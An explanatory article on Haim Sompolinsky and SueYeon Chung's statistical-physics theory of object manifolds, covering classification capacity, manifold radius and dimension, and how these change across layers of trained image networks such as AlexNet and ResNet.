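# Haim Sompolinsky's theory of object manifolds in brains and deep networks

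## Object manifolds and the problem of telling objects apart

The theory of object manifolds describes mathematically how many objects a population of neurons can represent in a form that a very simple downstream mechanism can use. Haim Sompolinsky and his collaborators have developed it since the mid-2010s using methods from statistical physics. Its central claim is that this number grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The constant of proportion, called the classification capacity, depends on the geometry of the responses to each object: how far they spread, over how many directions, and how strongly they overlap with the responses to other objects. The same mathematics applies to cells in visual cortex and units in an artificial network trained on images, so researchers can measure both on one scale.

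Sompolinsky trained as a physicist. He came to Harvard as a postdoctoral researcher in 1982, spent most of his career at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and joined Harvard's faculty in 2022, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Haim Sompolinsky awarded Brain Prize* (2024). The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' short biography, *Haim Sompolinsky* (2026), credits him with earlier theories of associative memory and of the balance between excitation and inhibition in cortex.

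SueYeon Chung developed much of the manifold theory as Sompolinsky's doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard, and is first author of its two founding papers. Daniel Lee, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, co-authored both. In her thesis, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, Chung (2017) thanks Lee for showing her how to turn a loose problem into a mathematically tractable one. Uri Cohen, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University, worked with the three of them on an algorithm that finds the best separating boundary when each object contributes infinitely many examples, which they needed to check the theory's predictions by simulation. The author lists do not show how they otherwise divided the work.

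### From firing rates to manifolds

Suppose an experimenter records the firing rates of N neurons while an animal looks at a picture. These N numbers form a point in a space with N axes, one per neuron. The human eye sends its signals to the brain through roughly a million retinal ganglion cells, so at that stage a single glimpse is a point in a space with about a million dimensions.

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) uses a dog as an example. If the dog turns by a few degrees, the firing rates change slightly, so the point moves slightly. If the dog turns all the way round, the point traces a closed loop. If its size also varies, the loop sweeps out a surface. The dog's object manifold is the full set of points it can produce as its angle, size, position, lighting and so on vary. A cat has another manifold. Recognising the dog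 means giving every point on the dog's manifold one answer and every point on the cat's a different answer.

A surface with only two parameters can bend through many more than two of the N directions, so the number of ways a picture can vary does not determine how many directions its manifold spans. The word "manifold" is also used a little loosely here. In mathematics it means a space that looks flat at close range. Real recordings are noisy and sample only a few views of each object, and Chung and Abbott (2021) acknowledge in *Neural population geometry* that such data are often just clouds of points presumed to have an underlying manifold.

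### Untangling, and why the readout is linear

The puzzle is older than the theory. Seung and Lee (2000), in *The Manifold Ways of Perception*, took up the question of how an observer sees one unchanging object in an image that never stops changing, and explained two algorithms, new at the time, for modelling that kind of variability. (This is the same Daniel Lee.)

In *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), DiCarlo and Cox used the geometry to form a hypothesis about the brain. They generated 120-by-120-pixel images of two faces under mild changes of pose, position, scale and lighting. In pixel space, the two manifolds wound around each other, even in a three-dimensional view chosen to bring out identity and pose. DiCarlo and Cox compared tangled manifolds to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the information about which face is present survives,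 but no flat cut can separate them. They hypothesized that the visual pathway untangles the manifolds, flattening them and pulling them apart stage by stage until a flat cut can separate them.

DiCarlo and Cox had fairly direct evidence for the end state. Simple linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), despite changes in position and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated early-vision population of equal size. The pictures of flattened manifolds are weaker support, because they came from simulated IT neurons whose tuning DiCarlo and Cox had set by hand. They did not know how the brain flattens the manifolds, and *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) still described the algorithm as little understood.

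Manifolds can be untangled without shrinking to points. IT neurons remain sensitive to an object's position and apparent size, and DiCarlo and Cox argued that this is useful because a flattened manifold preserves the object's pose for other tasks. A theory of recognition therefore has to account for manifolds that keep some size even at the last stage.

A linear readout, also called a perceptron, makes the "flat cut". It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a hyperplane, the flat boundary that divides an N-dimensional space in two. One reason to choose such a simple readout is that a single neuron could do this in one step, with the strengths of its synapses as the weights.

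The other reason for using a linear decoder is that it is sensitive to changes in how information is formatted. In *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture at an MIT summer course in 2015, Sompolinsky pointed out that later stages of a purely feedforward pathway add no net information to what the first stage contains, but can reformat it so that later computation becomes simpler. An unlimited decoder could in principle work straight from the retina, so it would be useless for detecting this change. Using a linear decoder remains a choice, and a population that fails the linear test may still serve a more capable circuit well.

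### The capacity for single points

Before manifolds, mathematicians and physicists had solved the problem for isolated points. Take P points in N dimensions and give each a label, plus or minus. There are 2^P ways to do so. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can realise:

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ]

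The only condition is that the points lie in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

For example, take N = 2 and P = 3, with the points at one, two and three o'clock on a clock face and the origin at the centre. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable labellings out of 8. The other two give two o'clock one label and both its neighbours the other, and no straight line through the centre can separate the middle point from the other two. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding points one at a time. If a fourth point is added at four o'clock, each of the six separable labellings extends to it in at least one way. Two of them, all plus and all minus, extend in both ways, because a line through the centre and the new point leaves the other three on one side, and tilting that line slightly can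 put the new point on either side. This gives 6 + 2 = 8 separable labellings out of 16.

Eight out of 16 is exactly half, and in every dimension N a hyperplane can realise half of all labellings when P = 2N. The important quantity is therefore the ratio P/N, called the load. As the load rises past 2, the fraction of labellings a hyperplane can realise falls, and the fall is steeper for larger N. At a load of 1.8, a hyperplane realises about 69% of labellings when N is 10, about 93% when N is 100 and practically all when N is 1,000. At a load of 2.2, it realises only about 9% when N is 100. For large populations, the fraction drops from nearly all to almost none around P = 2N, so the capacity for single points is two per neuron.

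Cover's count treats a boundary that barely scrapes past the points as a success. In practice one wants some clearance, since neural responses are noisy and new examples never fall exactly on old ones. The distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point is the margin, written κ. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner brought it into the theory in 1988 by looking at the problem from the other side. She held the points and their labels fixed and considered the space of all possible weight vectors. Each labelled point rules out the vectors that misplace it or pass too close to it, so the volume of acceptable vectors shrinks as points accumulate, and the capacity is the load at which it vanishes. To average over random points she used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. (Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, later reached her result without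 replicas.) For random points in a large space the answer is

1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, with t running from −∞ to κ,

where φ is the standard bell curve. One can read t as the distance from the boundary at which a point would lie by chance, with negative values on the wrong side. A point that already clears the margin costs nothing. A point that falls short costs the square of the shift it needs, and the readout runs out of room when the total cost reaches N. With no margin the integral is one half and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. A margin of 0.5, in units of the typical distance of a random point from a random hyperplane, lowers the capacity to about 0.96, and a margin of 1 to about 0.52.

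### Why a manifold is harder

Neither result applies to the dog's manifold. The manifold contains infinitely many points, so counting each one separately would give an infinite load and wrongly imply that separation is hopeless. The points all share one label and lie close together in a limited set of directions, which breaks both Cover's condition of general position and Gardner's assumption that the points are independent. Chung identified these strong correlations within a manifold as the reason the existing theory did not apply.

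A population of neurons that separates pets from livestock well may separate large animals from small ones poorly, and no single task can represent all 2^P ways of dividing P objects into two groups. Chung and colleagues therefore assign each whole manifold one of two labels with equal probability, and look for the largest load at which the two groups can still be separated with high probability. This makes capacity a property of the representation rather than of one particular task, and it keeps the averages calculable.

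Assigning labels at random makes the theory somewhat less realistic. Objects in the same useful category often evoke similar responses, which should make natural categories easier to separate than random ones. Recognising one particular object also means separating one manifold from all the rest, and for single points, such unbalanced labels are known to raise the capacity steeply.

### Line segments and balls

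Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, took the first step from points to manifolds; the paper appeared in *Physical Review E* the following year. They began with the simplest extended object, a line segment. It is a reasonable model of an object whose contrast varies, because contrast roughly scales the neural response up and down along one direction. Each segment has a random centre and a random direction and reaches a distance R either way, in units of the centre's distance from the origin. A hyperplane that puts both endpoints on the correct side has dealt with everything between them, so the infinity of points turns out to be harmless. With no margin the capacity is

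1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R.

At R = 0 the capacity is Cover's value of 2. At R = 1 the two endpoints of a segment are statistically independent, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points, and the capacity is 1. As R goes to infinity the segments become endless lines. The weight vector must then be perpendicular to all P lines, which leaves N − P dimensions in which to separate the centres. Setting P = 2(N − P) gives a capacity of 2/3, so extending points into endless lines reduces the capacity only by a factor of three. Simulations with N = 200 matched the predicted curve.

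Unlike points, segments can also touch the margin in more than one way. At capacity, some touch it at one end, some lie along it for their whole length, and others lie clear of it. The usual definition of a support vector, a data point that helps determine the boundary, had to be broadened to include these cases.

Balls in D dimensions stand for objects that vary in several ways at once, and capacity falls as D grows. At R = 1 the capacity is 2/(D + 1). When D is large and the balls are small, a ball behaves like its centre with an extra margin of R√D, because that is how far it typically reaches towards the boundary. For example, 1,000 neurons can support about 2,000 single points, but only about 520 100-dimensional balls whose radius is a tenth of the centre's distance from the origin. If the radius equals that distance, the number drops to about 20. For larger balls in many dimensions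 the capacity is close to (1 + 1/R²)/D, so beyond a certain size further growth matters little and capacity depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions.

A ball is a crude model of an object's manifold, though. It extends equally in all its directions, whereas real manifolds curve and extend far in some directions and hardly at all in others. Chung and colleagues also studied other regular shapes, including some with corners and flat faces, but all the manifolds in a given calculation had the same shape and size, and their positions were independent of one another. The calculation also assumed that the readout had access to every point on each manifold, which left open how well it would do after seeing only a few samples. In the 2015 lecture, Sompolinsky called the spherical case a very simple invariance problem and described his work with Chung and Lee on general shapes as still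 unfolding. That work became the general theory of 2017, which replaces the radius and dimension of a ball with an effective radius and dimension for a manifold of any shape.

### The larger ambition

In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) make a broader claim for these quantities. They hypothesise that the geometric properties of manifolds are "powerful order parameters". In physics, an order parameter is a number, or a small set of numbers, that describes the collective state of a system with very many parts. In a magnet it is the magnetisation, the average alignment of the atoms. This average is enough to predict whether a piece of iron will attract a nail, and it rises sharply from zero when the iron cools through a critical temperature. Li and colleagues propose that the radius, dimension and correlations of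 manifolds similarly describe a population of neurons, linking the responses of thousands of cells to what an animal or a network can do with them. They extend the idea beyond visual objects to words and concepts.

Li and colleagues most want to explain generalization, the ability to respond correctly to something new. Capacity does not measure this directly, since it concerns views of an object that the readout has already taken into account. They use the margin as a proxy, because if the boundary is far from every known view of the dog, an unfamiliar view is more likely to fall on the correct side of it.

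## How a manifold's shape sets the capacity

Chung and colleagues published the general theory in *Physical Review X* in July 2018. They calculate a manifold's effective radius and dimension from the points on it that the separating boundary depends on.

### The limits

Suppose that each of P manifolds extends in D directions of the N-dimensional response space, and that each has its own orientation. If every manifold shrinks to its centre, the capacity is Cover's value of 2. If every manifold grows without limit, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all PD directions, as with endless lines, and at capacity P = 2(N − PD). Manifolds of finite size fall in between:

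1/2 ≤ 1/α_c ≤ 1/2 + D.

For any fixed D, then, the number of separable manifolds grows in proportion to N. At D = 20, the limits on capacity differ by a factor of 41, and the actual capacity depends on the manifolds' size and shape.

### One point for each manifold

Of all the boundaries that separate the manifolds, take the one with the largest margin. Its weight vector is always a sum with one term per manifold:

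w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_P y_P x_P.

Here y is a manifold's label, plus or minus one, and λ is zero or positive. The vector x, which Chung and colleagues call the anchor point, is a point in the manifold's convex hull, which consists of the manifold and all weighted averages of its points. Separating only the P anchor points would give the same boundary. If the other manifolds or the labels change, the boundary turns and meets the dog's manifold at a different anchor point, perhaps at a side view instead of a front view.

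The dog's manifold is affected only by D + 1 components of w: one for each direction in which the manifold extends and one for the direction of its centre. Multiply them by the dog's label and call the resulting vector V. The sum above then splits V into two parts,

V = T + λS,

where S is the dog's own anchor point and T collects the contributions of all the other manifolds. Those manifolds have random orientations, so T is a sum of very many small random terms. It behaves like D + 1 independent draws from a standard bell curve. This is the mean-field step, which replaces thousands of other manifolds with noise of known statistics.

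The rest is geometry. If T alone already puts the whole manifold on the correct side with the required margin κ, then λ = 0 and nothing needs to change. Otherwise V is the acceptable vector closest to T. The capacity follows from the squared distance between the two:

1/α_c = ⟨F(T)⟩, where F(T) is the smallest ‖V − T‖² for which V·S ≥ κ at every point S of the manifold.

The angle brackets denote an average over T. The formula can be understood by fixing the squared length of w at N. If the P terms in w are nearly perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add up to N. Each squared length is λ²‖S‖², which equals F(T), so the average of F(T) is N/P. For a single point, the formula reduces to Gardner's, in which each point contributes the square of its shortfall.

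The short argument wrongly treats the λs as independent of the manifolds' random positions, when they depend on those positions. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem with a full replica calculation. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, explain why the short argument still gives the right capacity. They use the cavity method, which adds one neuron or one manifold to a problem that is already solved and tracks how the existing solution responds. The response introduces a correction factor, which for single points equals one minus the ratio of the number of points on the margin to N. The short argument gets the λs wrong because it omits this factor, but the factor rescales them all equally, which leaves the boundary in the same place and the capacity unchanged.

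### How a manifold meets the margin

T consists of t₀, its component along the manifold's centre, and t, its D components along the manifold's own directions. When t₀ is large and positive, the manifold is *interior*, meaning that all of it lies beyond the margin and T needs no adjustment. At lower values of t₀, the manifold is *touching*, meaning that a single point on its edge, the anchor, lies on the margin.

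When t₀ is very negative, the smallest sufficient change is to turn the boundary parallel to the manifold, so that the whole manifold lies in the margin plane. The manifold is then *fully supporting*, and its anchor point is inside its convex hull. At zero margin, the squared size of this change is t₀² + ‖t‖². The average of ‖t‖² is D, which gives the D in the upper limit on 1/α_c. Manifolds with corners and flat faces, including any finite cloud of sampled responses, can also touch the margin plane along an edge or a face.

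At zero margin, about half of very small manifolds are interior and half are touching. About half of very large manifolds are fully supporting, and the rest meet the margin plane at an angle close to zero.

### Radius and dimension

Let s be the anchor point's position relative to the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and let ŝ be the direction of s. Chung and colleagues define

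R_M² = ⟨‖s‖²⟩ and D_M = ⟨(t·ŝ)²⟩.

An interior manifold has no effect on the boundary, but it still contributes to these averages through its point nearest the margin. R_M is the typical distance of the anchor points from the centre. D_M measures how many components of the random vector t the anchor point can point against. It is the average square of t · ŝ, where ŝ is the anchor point's direction from the centre. On a ball, the anchor point lies directly opposite t, so the size of this product is the full length of t and its average square is D. On a line segment, ŝ has only two possible directions, so the product depends on only one component of t and D_M is 1.

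When D_M is large, and in practice about 5 is enough, the product t·s stays close to −R_M√D_M. The other details of the shape then drop out, and at zero margin

α_c ≈ α₀( R_M√D_M / √(1 + R_M²) ),

where α₀ is Gardner's capacity for points with a margin. As with small balls, the centre needs extra clearance, here R_M√D_M. The denominator corrects for the anchor points' greater distance from the origin. If R_M√D_M is well above 1, the formula simplifies to

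α_c ≈ (1 + 1/R_M²) / D_M.

Balls are a good test of these approximations because Chung and colleagues had already found the exact capacity for balls. The table gives the number of 20-dimensional balls that 1,000 neurons can support.

| Radius | Exact | From α₀ | Large-size formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | does not apply |
| 0.2 | 612 | 598 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 95 | 91 | 100 |
| unlimited | 49 | 48 | 50 |

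Most of the loss in capacity occurs at small radii. A radius of one fifth of the centre's distance from the origin reduces capacity by more than two thirds. Capacity begins to fall steeply when the radius is near 1/√D, which is about 0.22 here. Beyond a radius of 1, further growth can at most halve the remaining capacity. Halving the dimension raises the number of objects from 612 to about 850 at radius 0.2, and from 95 to 182 at radius 1.

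### Why ordinary variance is not enough

The boundary depends on the points of a manifold that it is likely to touch, whereas variance is calculated from all the points equally. Chung and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ellipsoid that has 10 long axes of length r and 190 short axes a tenth as long. If points are spread evenly over a sphere that is then stretched into this shape, their root-mean-square distance from the centre is only 0.24r, because most of the axes are short. When the ellipsoid is small, its anchor points lie about 0.92r from the centre, because they cluster near the long axes, where the ellipsoid extends furthest towards a boundary.

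When the ellipsoid is small, its D_M is about 14, far below 200. An ordinary participation ratio computed from the squared axis lengths is also 14, so D_M adds nothing new at this size. As the ellipsoid grows, the participation ratio stays at 14 because it ignores overall size, but D_M rises to about 19 at r = 1, 65 at r = 3 and 192 at r = 10. Once the long axes are large, the weight vector has to be nearly perpendicular to them, and the short axes begin to affect D_M.

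Even for small manifolds, shape can make the participation ratio and D_M differ. For example, a manifold might consist of 200 points, one at each end of 100 perpendicular axes of equal length. The variance is the same along every axis, so the participation ratio is 100. But a boundary approaching from a random direction first touches the point whose axis is best aligned with that direction. The theory's formula for many dimensions gives a D_M of 2 ln D, where D is the number of axes, or about 9 in this case. Small ring-shaped manifolds, such as the one an object traces as it makes a full turn, follow roughly the same logarithmic rule.

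### Unequal labels and mixed shapes

The derivation assumes that all manifolds have the same shape, that their orientations are random and independent, and that their labels are random and balanced. It also assumes very large N and P with a fixed D, no noise, and a single linear readout that makes no errors.

The assumption that all manifolds have the same shape is the easiest to drop. For a mixture, 1/α_c is the average of the values for the different kinds of manifold. If half the objects are points and half are 20-dimensional balls of radius 1, then 1,000 neurons can support about 182 objects. This is much closer to the 95 for balls alone than to the 2,000 for points, so a few badly tangled objects can use up most of a population's capacity.

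Chung and colleagues also analysed unbalanced labels, which arise when a readout must pick out one object among many. If only a small fraction f of the labels are positive, the readout can shift its threshold towards the minority, and for points the capacity grows as 1/(f|ln f|). This gain is smaller for manifolds, because the threshold has to shift further to clear larger ones. The gain is substantial only while f R_g² is well below 1, where R_g is the radius computed as if the manifold were small. For one object in 1,000, the gain disappears as R_g approaches about 30. The same calculation shows that R_M and D_M depend on the labels as well as on shape. With sparse labels, manifolds of identical shape have a much higher D_M in the minority class than in the majority class.

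Measured manifolds don't fit the assumption of a fixed D well, because they usually extend at least slightly in every available direction. Chung and colleagues tested the theory on an ellipsoid whose axis lengths came from the responses of the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, to one class of photographs. The ellipsoid extended in 1,023 of 1,024 dimensions, but its effective dimension, D_M, was only about 15 when the ellipsoid was small, and the theory still matched simulations.

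### Correlated manifolds

Independent orientations are less realistic, because cats and dogs evoke similar responses, and turning either animal may change those responses in similar ways. In 2020 Sompolinsky's group corrected approximately for the similarity between responses to different objects by removing a few directions that many manifold centres shared. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, found that this correction fails when correlations are strong, and that it overestimates capacity in the later layers of one image network. Their formula keeps the "smallest sufficient change" of the original theory but measures its size with a distance that depends on the correlations.

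For balls the result is simple. If ψ is the correlation between centres and γ the correlation between corresponding axes, then at zero margin the capacity depends on them only through an effective radius,

R√(1 − γ) / √(1 − ψ).

Correlation between the manifolds' centres lowers capacity, as enlarging the manifolds would, while correlation between their axes raises it, as shrinking them would. In the 20-dimensional example with radius 0.2, a centre correlation of 0.75 doubles the effective radius and cuts the number of objects that can be separated from 612 to about 280. The same correlation between axes halves the effective radius and raises the number to about 1,050. Shared axes help because the weight vector can be perpendicular to one set of directions for all the objects.

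### Finite recordings

An experiment records a limited number of neurons and objects, in one particular arrangement. Chi-Ning Chou, Chung and others adapted the theory to such data under the name GLUE, for Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency. As *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) explains, GLUE projects the measured manifolds onto random subspaces and defines capacity as P/N_crit, where N_crit is the number of dimensions at which separation succeeds about half the time. This procedure can show that one representation needs fewer dimensions than another, even if an ordinary classifier with access to every neuron separates the manifolds equally well in both.

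GLUE obtains its radius and dimension by rearranging the capacity formula, a step that *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) sets out. Take a random vector and project it onto the cone of all non-negative combinations of the anchor points. Let a be the squared length of the projection, and let b be the squared length after subtracting the manifolds' centres from their anchor points. By simple algebra,

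a = b / (1 + (b − a)/a).

Averaged per manifold, a gives 1/α_c and b gives the dimension D, while (b − a)/a serves as 1/R². The capacity is then (1 + 1/R²)/D, which has the same form as the large-size formula, but GLUE uses it for manifolds of every size. GLUE's radius and dimension for small manifolds therefore need not equal the R_M and D_M of 2018.

GLUE also measures how closely the anchor points' centres and axes align across manifolds. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) says that axis alignment lowers capacity because it makes random projections less diverse. Wakhloo and colleagues derived the opposite for balls and confirmed it by simulation, which is stronger evidence for that case. But GLUE's alignment is a different quantity from their correlation γ, and other shapes may behave differently.

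### Noise, nonlinear readouts and continuous variables

Real readouts make errors, and a boundary that allows a few can leave a wider margin for the other inputs. *Soft-margin classification of object manifolds* (Cohen and Sompolinsky, 2022) extended the theory to such boundaries, with a parameter c that sets the penalty for errors. For noiseless points, a higher penalty always gives fewer errors. If the inputs have noise of variance σ², a penalty of roughly 1/σ² works best.

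They also considered a readout that learns only from the centres of balls and then classifies random points on them. Here the radius acts as extra noise, raising the total variance to σ² + R², and the dimension has no effect. Dimension matters for capacity because the readout must classify every point on each manifold correctly, and the worst-placed point can lie further towards the wrong side when the manifold extends in more directions.

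*Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (Mignacco, Chou and Chung, 2024) replaces the single linear readout with several. K fixed hyperplanes divide the response space into 2^K regions, each with its own linear readout. For random points and perpendicular hyperplanes, the capacity is 2^(K+1), so three hyperplanes raise it from 2 to 16. The number of adjustable weights grows by the same factor, so capacity per weight stays at 2. The advantage of nonlinear capacity is that it can detect changes in the early layers of deep networks, where linear capacity is near its lower limit and hardly varies.

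Some tasks require a number, such as an object's position, instead of a yes or no. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) groups responses into manifolds by the value of the variable and requires the weighted sum to fall within a tolerance ε of the correct value at every point of each manifold. For single points with zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, compared with 2 for classification, because N weights can satisfy at most N independent equations. For balls, capacity depends on the dimension, on the tolerance relative to the spread of the target values, and on the same effective radius that Wakhloo and colleagues found for classification.

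## Measurements in trained image networks

Artificial networks are convenient for testing the theory because a researcher can read every unit, present any number of images and alter the responses. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky measured object manifolds in AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015). All three networks had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

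### Photographs and warped images

For each measurement on photographs, Cohen and colleagues used 50 categories, such as the giant panda, and a random sample of 4,096 units in each layer. They repeated the measurement with five different draws of categories. They treated the responses to the photographs in each category as a manifold made up of separate points, or a point cloud. Some clouds used all of the roughly 1,000 photographs in a category, and others used only the 10% that AlexNet classified correctly with the most confidence. These are object manifolds in a loose sense, since the photographs in the panda category, for example, show different pandas against different backgrounds.

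To get closer to the theory's model of a single object in varying positions, the researchers also shifted or sheared individual photographs in small steps. The corners of the object moved by up to 16 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide. The network's responses form a smooth curve when one parameter varies and a surface when two vary.

One control was to run the same images through networks with random weights, which showed how much the architecture achieves without training. The other was to shuffle the photographs among the categories, which gave clouds of the same size with no common subject.

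### From the pixels to the last layer

For the high-confidence photographs in AlexNet, the effective dimension D_M fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before classification. The effective radius R_M fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. Capacity started at the level of the shuffled photographs and rose about tenfold. In a network with random weights, capacity barely rose, so most of the improvement comes from training.

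The starting values are close to those expected for unrelated photographs, so in pixel space, pictures of pandas are hardly easier to separate from other pictures than a random set would be. For M unrelated points per manifold, the theory gives a radius of √(π − 1), or 1.46, a dimension of about 0.73M and a capacity of 2/M. A set of 110 unrelated photographs would therefore have a dimension of about 81.

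Selecting photographs by AlexNet's confidence does not explain the result. That selection could exaggerate how compact the network's final manifolds are, but the gain over shuffled photographs was even larger for whole categories. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Their final capacities were higher than AlexNet's, in line with their better accuracy on ImageNet.

Most of the rise in capacity came in the last few layers. This is partly because capacity varies as 1/D_M, so the same reduction in dimension raises capacity more when the dimension is already low. At a radius of 1.4, going from 80 dimensions to 60 adds about 0.006 to the capacity, while going from 40 to 20 adds about 0.038. Early layers can therefore do useful work that barely raises the capacity until later layers reduce the dimension further.

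The smooth manifolds changed differently from the point clouds. The first convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over the image, sharply reduced the dimension of the shifted images. Their radius fell in that layer, changed little in the middle layers, and fell again in the fully connected layers near the end, whereas the radius of the point clouds fell steadily. For the most strongly warped images, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

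### Dimension, radius and correlations

The large-size formula, (1 + 1/R_M²)/D_M, shows roughly how much each change contributes. The table uses the rounded AlexNet figures, in which the dimension falls from 80 to 20 and the radius from 1.4 to 0.8.

| What changes | Capacity | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.019 | 1 |
| Radius only | 0.032 | 1.7 |
| Dimension only | 0.076 | 4 |
| Both | 0.128 | 6.8 |

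The total is less than the measured tenfold gain, partly because the starting figures are only lower bounds, and partly because the formula uses the mean radius and dimension, while the capacity of a mixed set depends on the mean of 1/α_c over its manifolds.

Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the manifolds with balls. When the balls had the measured dimension but kept the radius found at the pixels, their capacity was about 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The table gives a similar figure for the last layer, 4/6.8, or 59%. When the balls had the measured radius but kept the pixel dimension, capacity improved only slightly. Dimension therefore matters more, although radius becomes more important towards the last layers.

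Balls with the measured radius and dimension had nearly the same capacity as the real manifolds. For the point clouds, this is a weaker test than it looks, because the radius, dimension and capacity all come from the same anchor-point calculation. A stricter test on smooth manifolds used balls placed at the real centres and aligned with the real axes, with their capacity found by direct classification. The results still agreed.

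Training also made the centres of different manifolds point in less similar directions. In the trained AlexNet, these centre correlations decreased from layer to layer, but with random weights they stayed high. To test whether the correlations affect capacity, Cohen and colleagues moved the centres to random positions without changing the manifolds' shapes. Capacity rose, especially in the early layers, where the correlations had been strongest. Separately, they enlarged every manifold about its own centre, and capacity fell. They did not change the dimension of the real manifolds in this way, so the evidence that dimension has a larger role comes from the balls.

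### What the parts of a network do

AlexNet and VGG-16 consist mainly of a few repeated operations, two of which have nearly opposite effects. One is the ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. It usually reduced the centre correlations and the radius but increased the dimension. One would expect this if each image leaves a different subset of units active, because responses to different objects would then overlap less, while the variation within each object would spread over more directions.

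Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, which discards some information about a feature's exact position. Max pooling reduced radius and dimension but usually increased the centre correlations, presumably because pooling over space makes responses to different objects more alike.

Neither convolutions nor fully connected operations had a consistent effect on their own, but sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling consistently lowered the correlations and tended to lower the radius and dimension. A fully connected operation followed by a ReLU reduced radius and dimension but sometimes raised correlations. Networks with random weights contain the same operations but show almost no net gain, so the benefit depends on training the weights to turn these opposing effects into an overall improvement.

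### Checking the theory by direct classification

The capacities above come from the mean-field theory. Cohen and colleagues also measured capacity directly, using the random-projection test that GLUE later adopted. These measurements agreed well with the theory for both kinds of manifold, across layers with widely different capacities.

The measured capacity changed only modestly with the number of objects and levelled off at about 50 objects. Radius and dimension changed little once the sample contained more than several hundred units. Both results support the theory's central claim that the number of separable objects grows in proportion to the number of neurons, although the experiments covered a limited range.

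The agreement is less reliable where responses to different objects are strongly correlated, because the theoretical values depend on the approximate correction that Wakhloo and colleagues later found inadequate.

### Sampling and test accuracy

The absolute capacity of a point cloud depends on how many images it contains. Even unrelated photographs have a capacity of 0.02 with 100 images per category and 0.002 with 1,000. Capacities from different studies therefore can't be usefully compared unless the samples were equally large, so comparison with shuffled photographs is more informative. Smooth manifolds largely avoid this problem because researchers can add intermediate positions until the capacity stops changing.

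More seriously, capacity does not measure accuracy on new images. The whole categories contained about 1,000 photographs each, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per category, so the networks must have trained on most of the photographs. Cohen and colleagues expected a smaller radius and dimension to improve generalization but did not test this.

The proxy that Li and colleagues use for test accuracy, the margin, follows from the same two quantities. At a load α below capacity, the large-size theory gives a margin of

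κ = √((1 + R_M²)/α) − R_M√D_M,

in units of the centre's distance from the origin. In a ResNet, this margin grew sevenfold from the pixels to the last layer.

The direction of the change is more informative than the factor of seven, because Li and colleagues set the load close to the lowest capacity of any layer. At that load the margin at the pixels is almost zero, so dividing by it gives an unstable ratio. With the rounded AlexNet figures, the margin grows by a factor of 1.9 if the load is half the pixel capacity, 9 if it is 90% of that capacity and about 90 if it is 99%.

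Li and colleagues also consider neural collapse, the hypothesis that long training shrinks each category to a single point in the last layer. If that happened, the shape of the manifolds would no longer matter. They conclude that measurements in networks and in IT do not support this hypothesis, and AlexNet's final radius of 0.8 is far from zero.

### How learning might produce this geometry

Li and colleagues use a statistical theory of very wide, fully connected networks to explain why training has these effects. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly with many settings of its weights. The theory averages over these settings, favouring small weights, to calculate how similar each layer's responses are for each pair of images. The resulting table of similarities is called a kernel.

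If the network is infinitely wide and the training set finite, the average kernel is the same as with random weights, so learning leaves no trace in it. If the training set grows in proportion to the width N, the average kernel in each layer becomes

K = K_random + (1/N) Y G Yᵀ,

where Y holds the training labels and G is a small matrix that depends on the layer and the task. The added term makes responses to images with the same label more alike. It is small, but it acts in the few directions that matter for the task. When the theory favours small weights strongly enough, K_random shrinks from layer to layer while the added term does not, so the categories stand out more with depth.

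Li and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A trained network with one hidden layer made much smaller errors on new digits than a network of the same width whose hidden weights stayed random. In deeper ReLU networks, the calculated distance between the centres of different digits' manifolds, relative to the manifolds' size, grew with depth. The manifolds' dimension, measured here by the participation ratio, did not consistently rise or fall with depth, a pattern similar to that in networks trained on photographs. In the infinite-width theory, the relative distance stayed constant and the dimension only grew.

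The researchers describe these geometric results as preliminary. The networks lack convolutions, and the formula for ReLU networks is a heuristic extension of an exact result for linear networks, so it breaks down when there are many layers. The theory also mainly covers the lazy regime, in which hidden layers change little during training.

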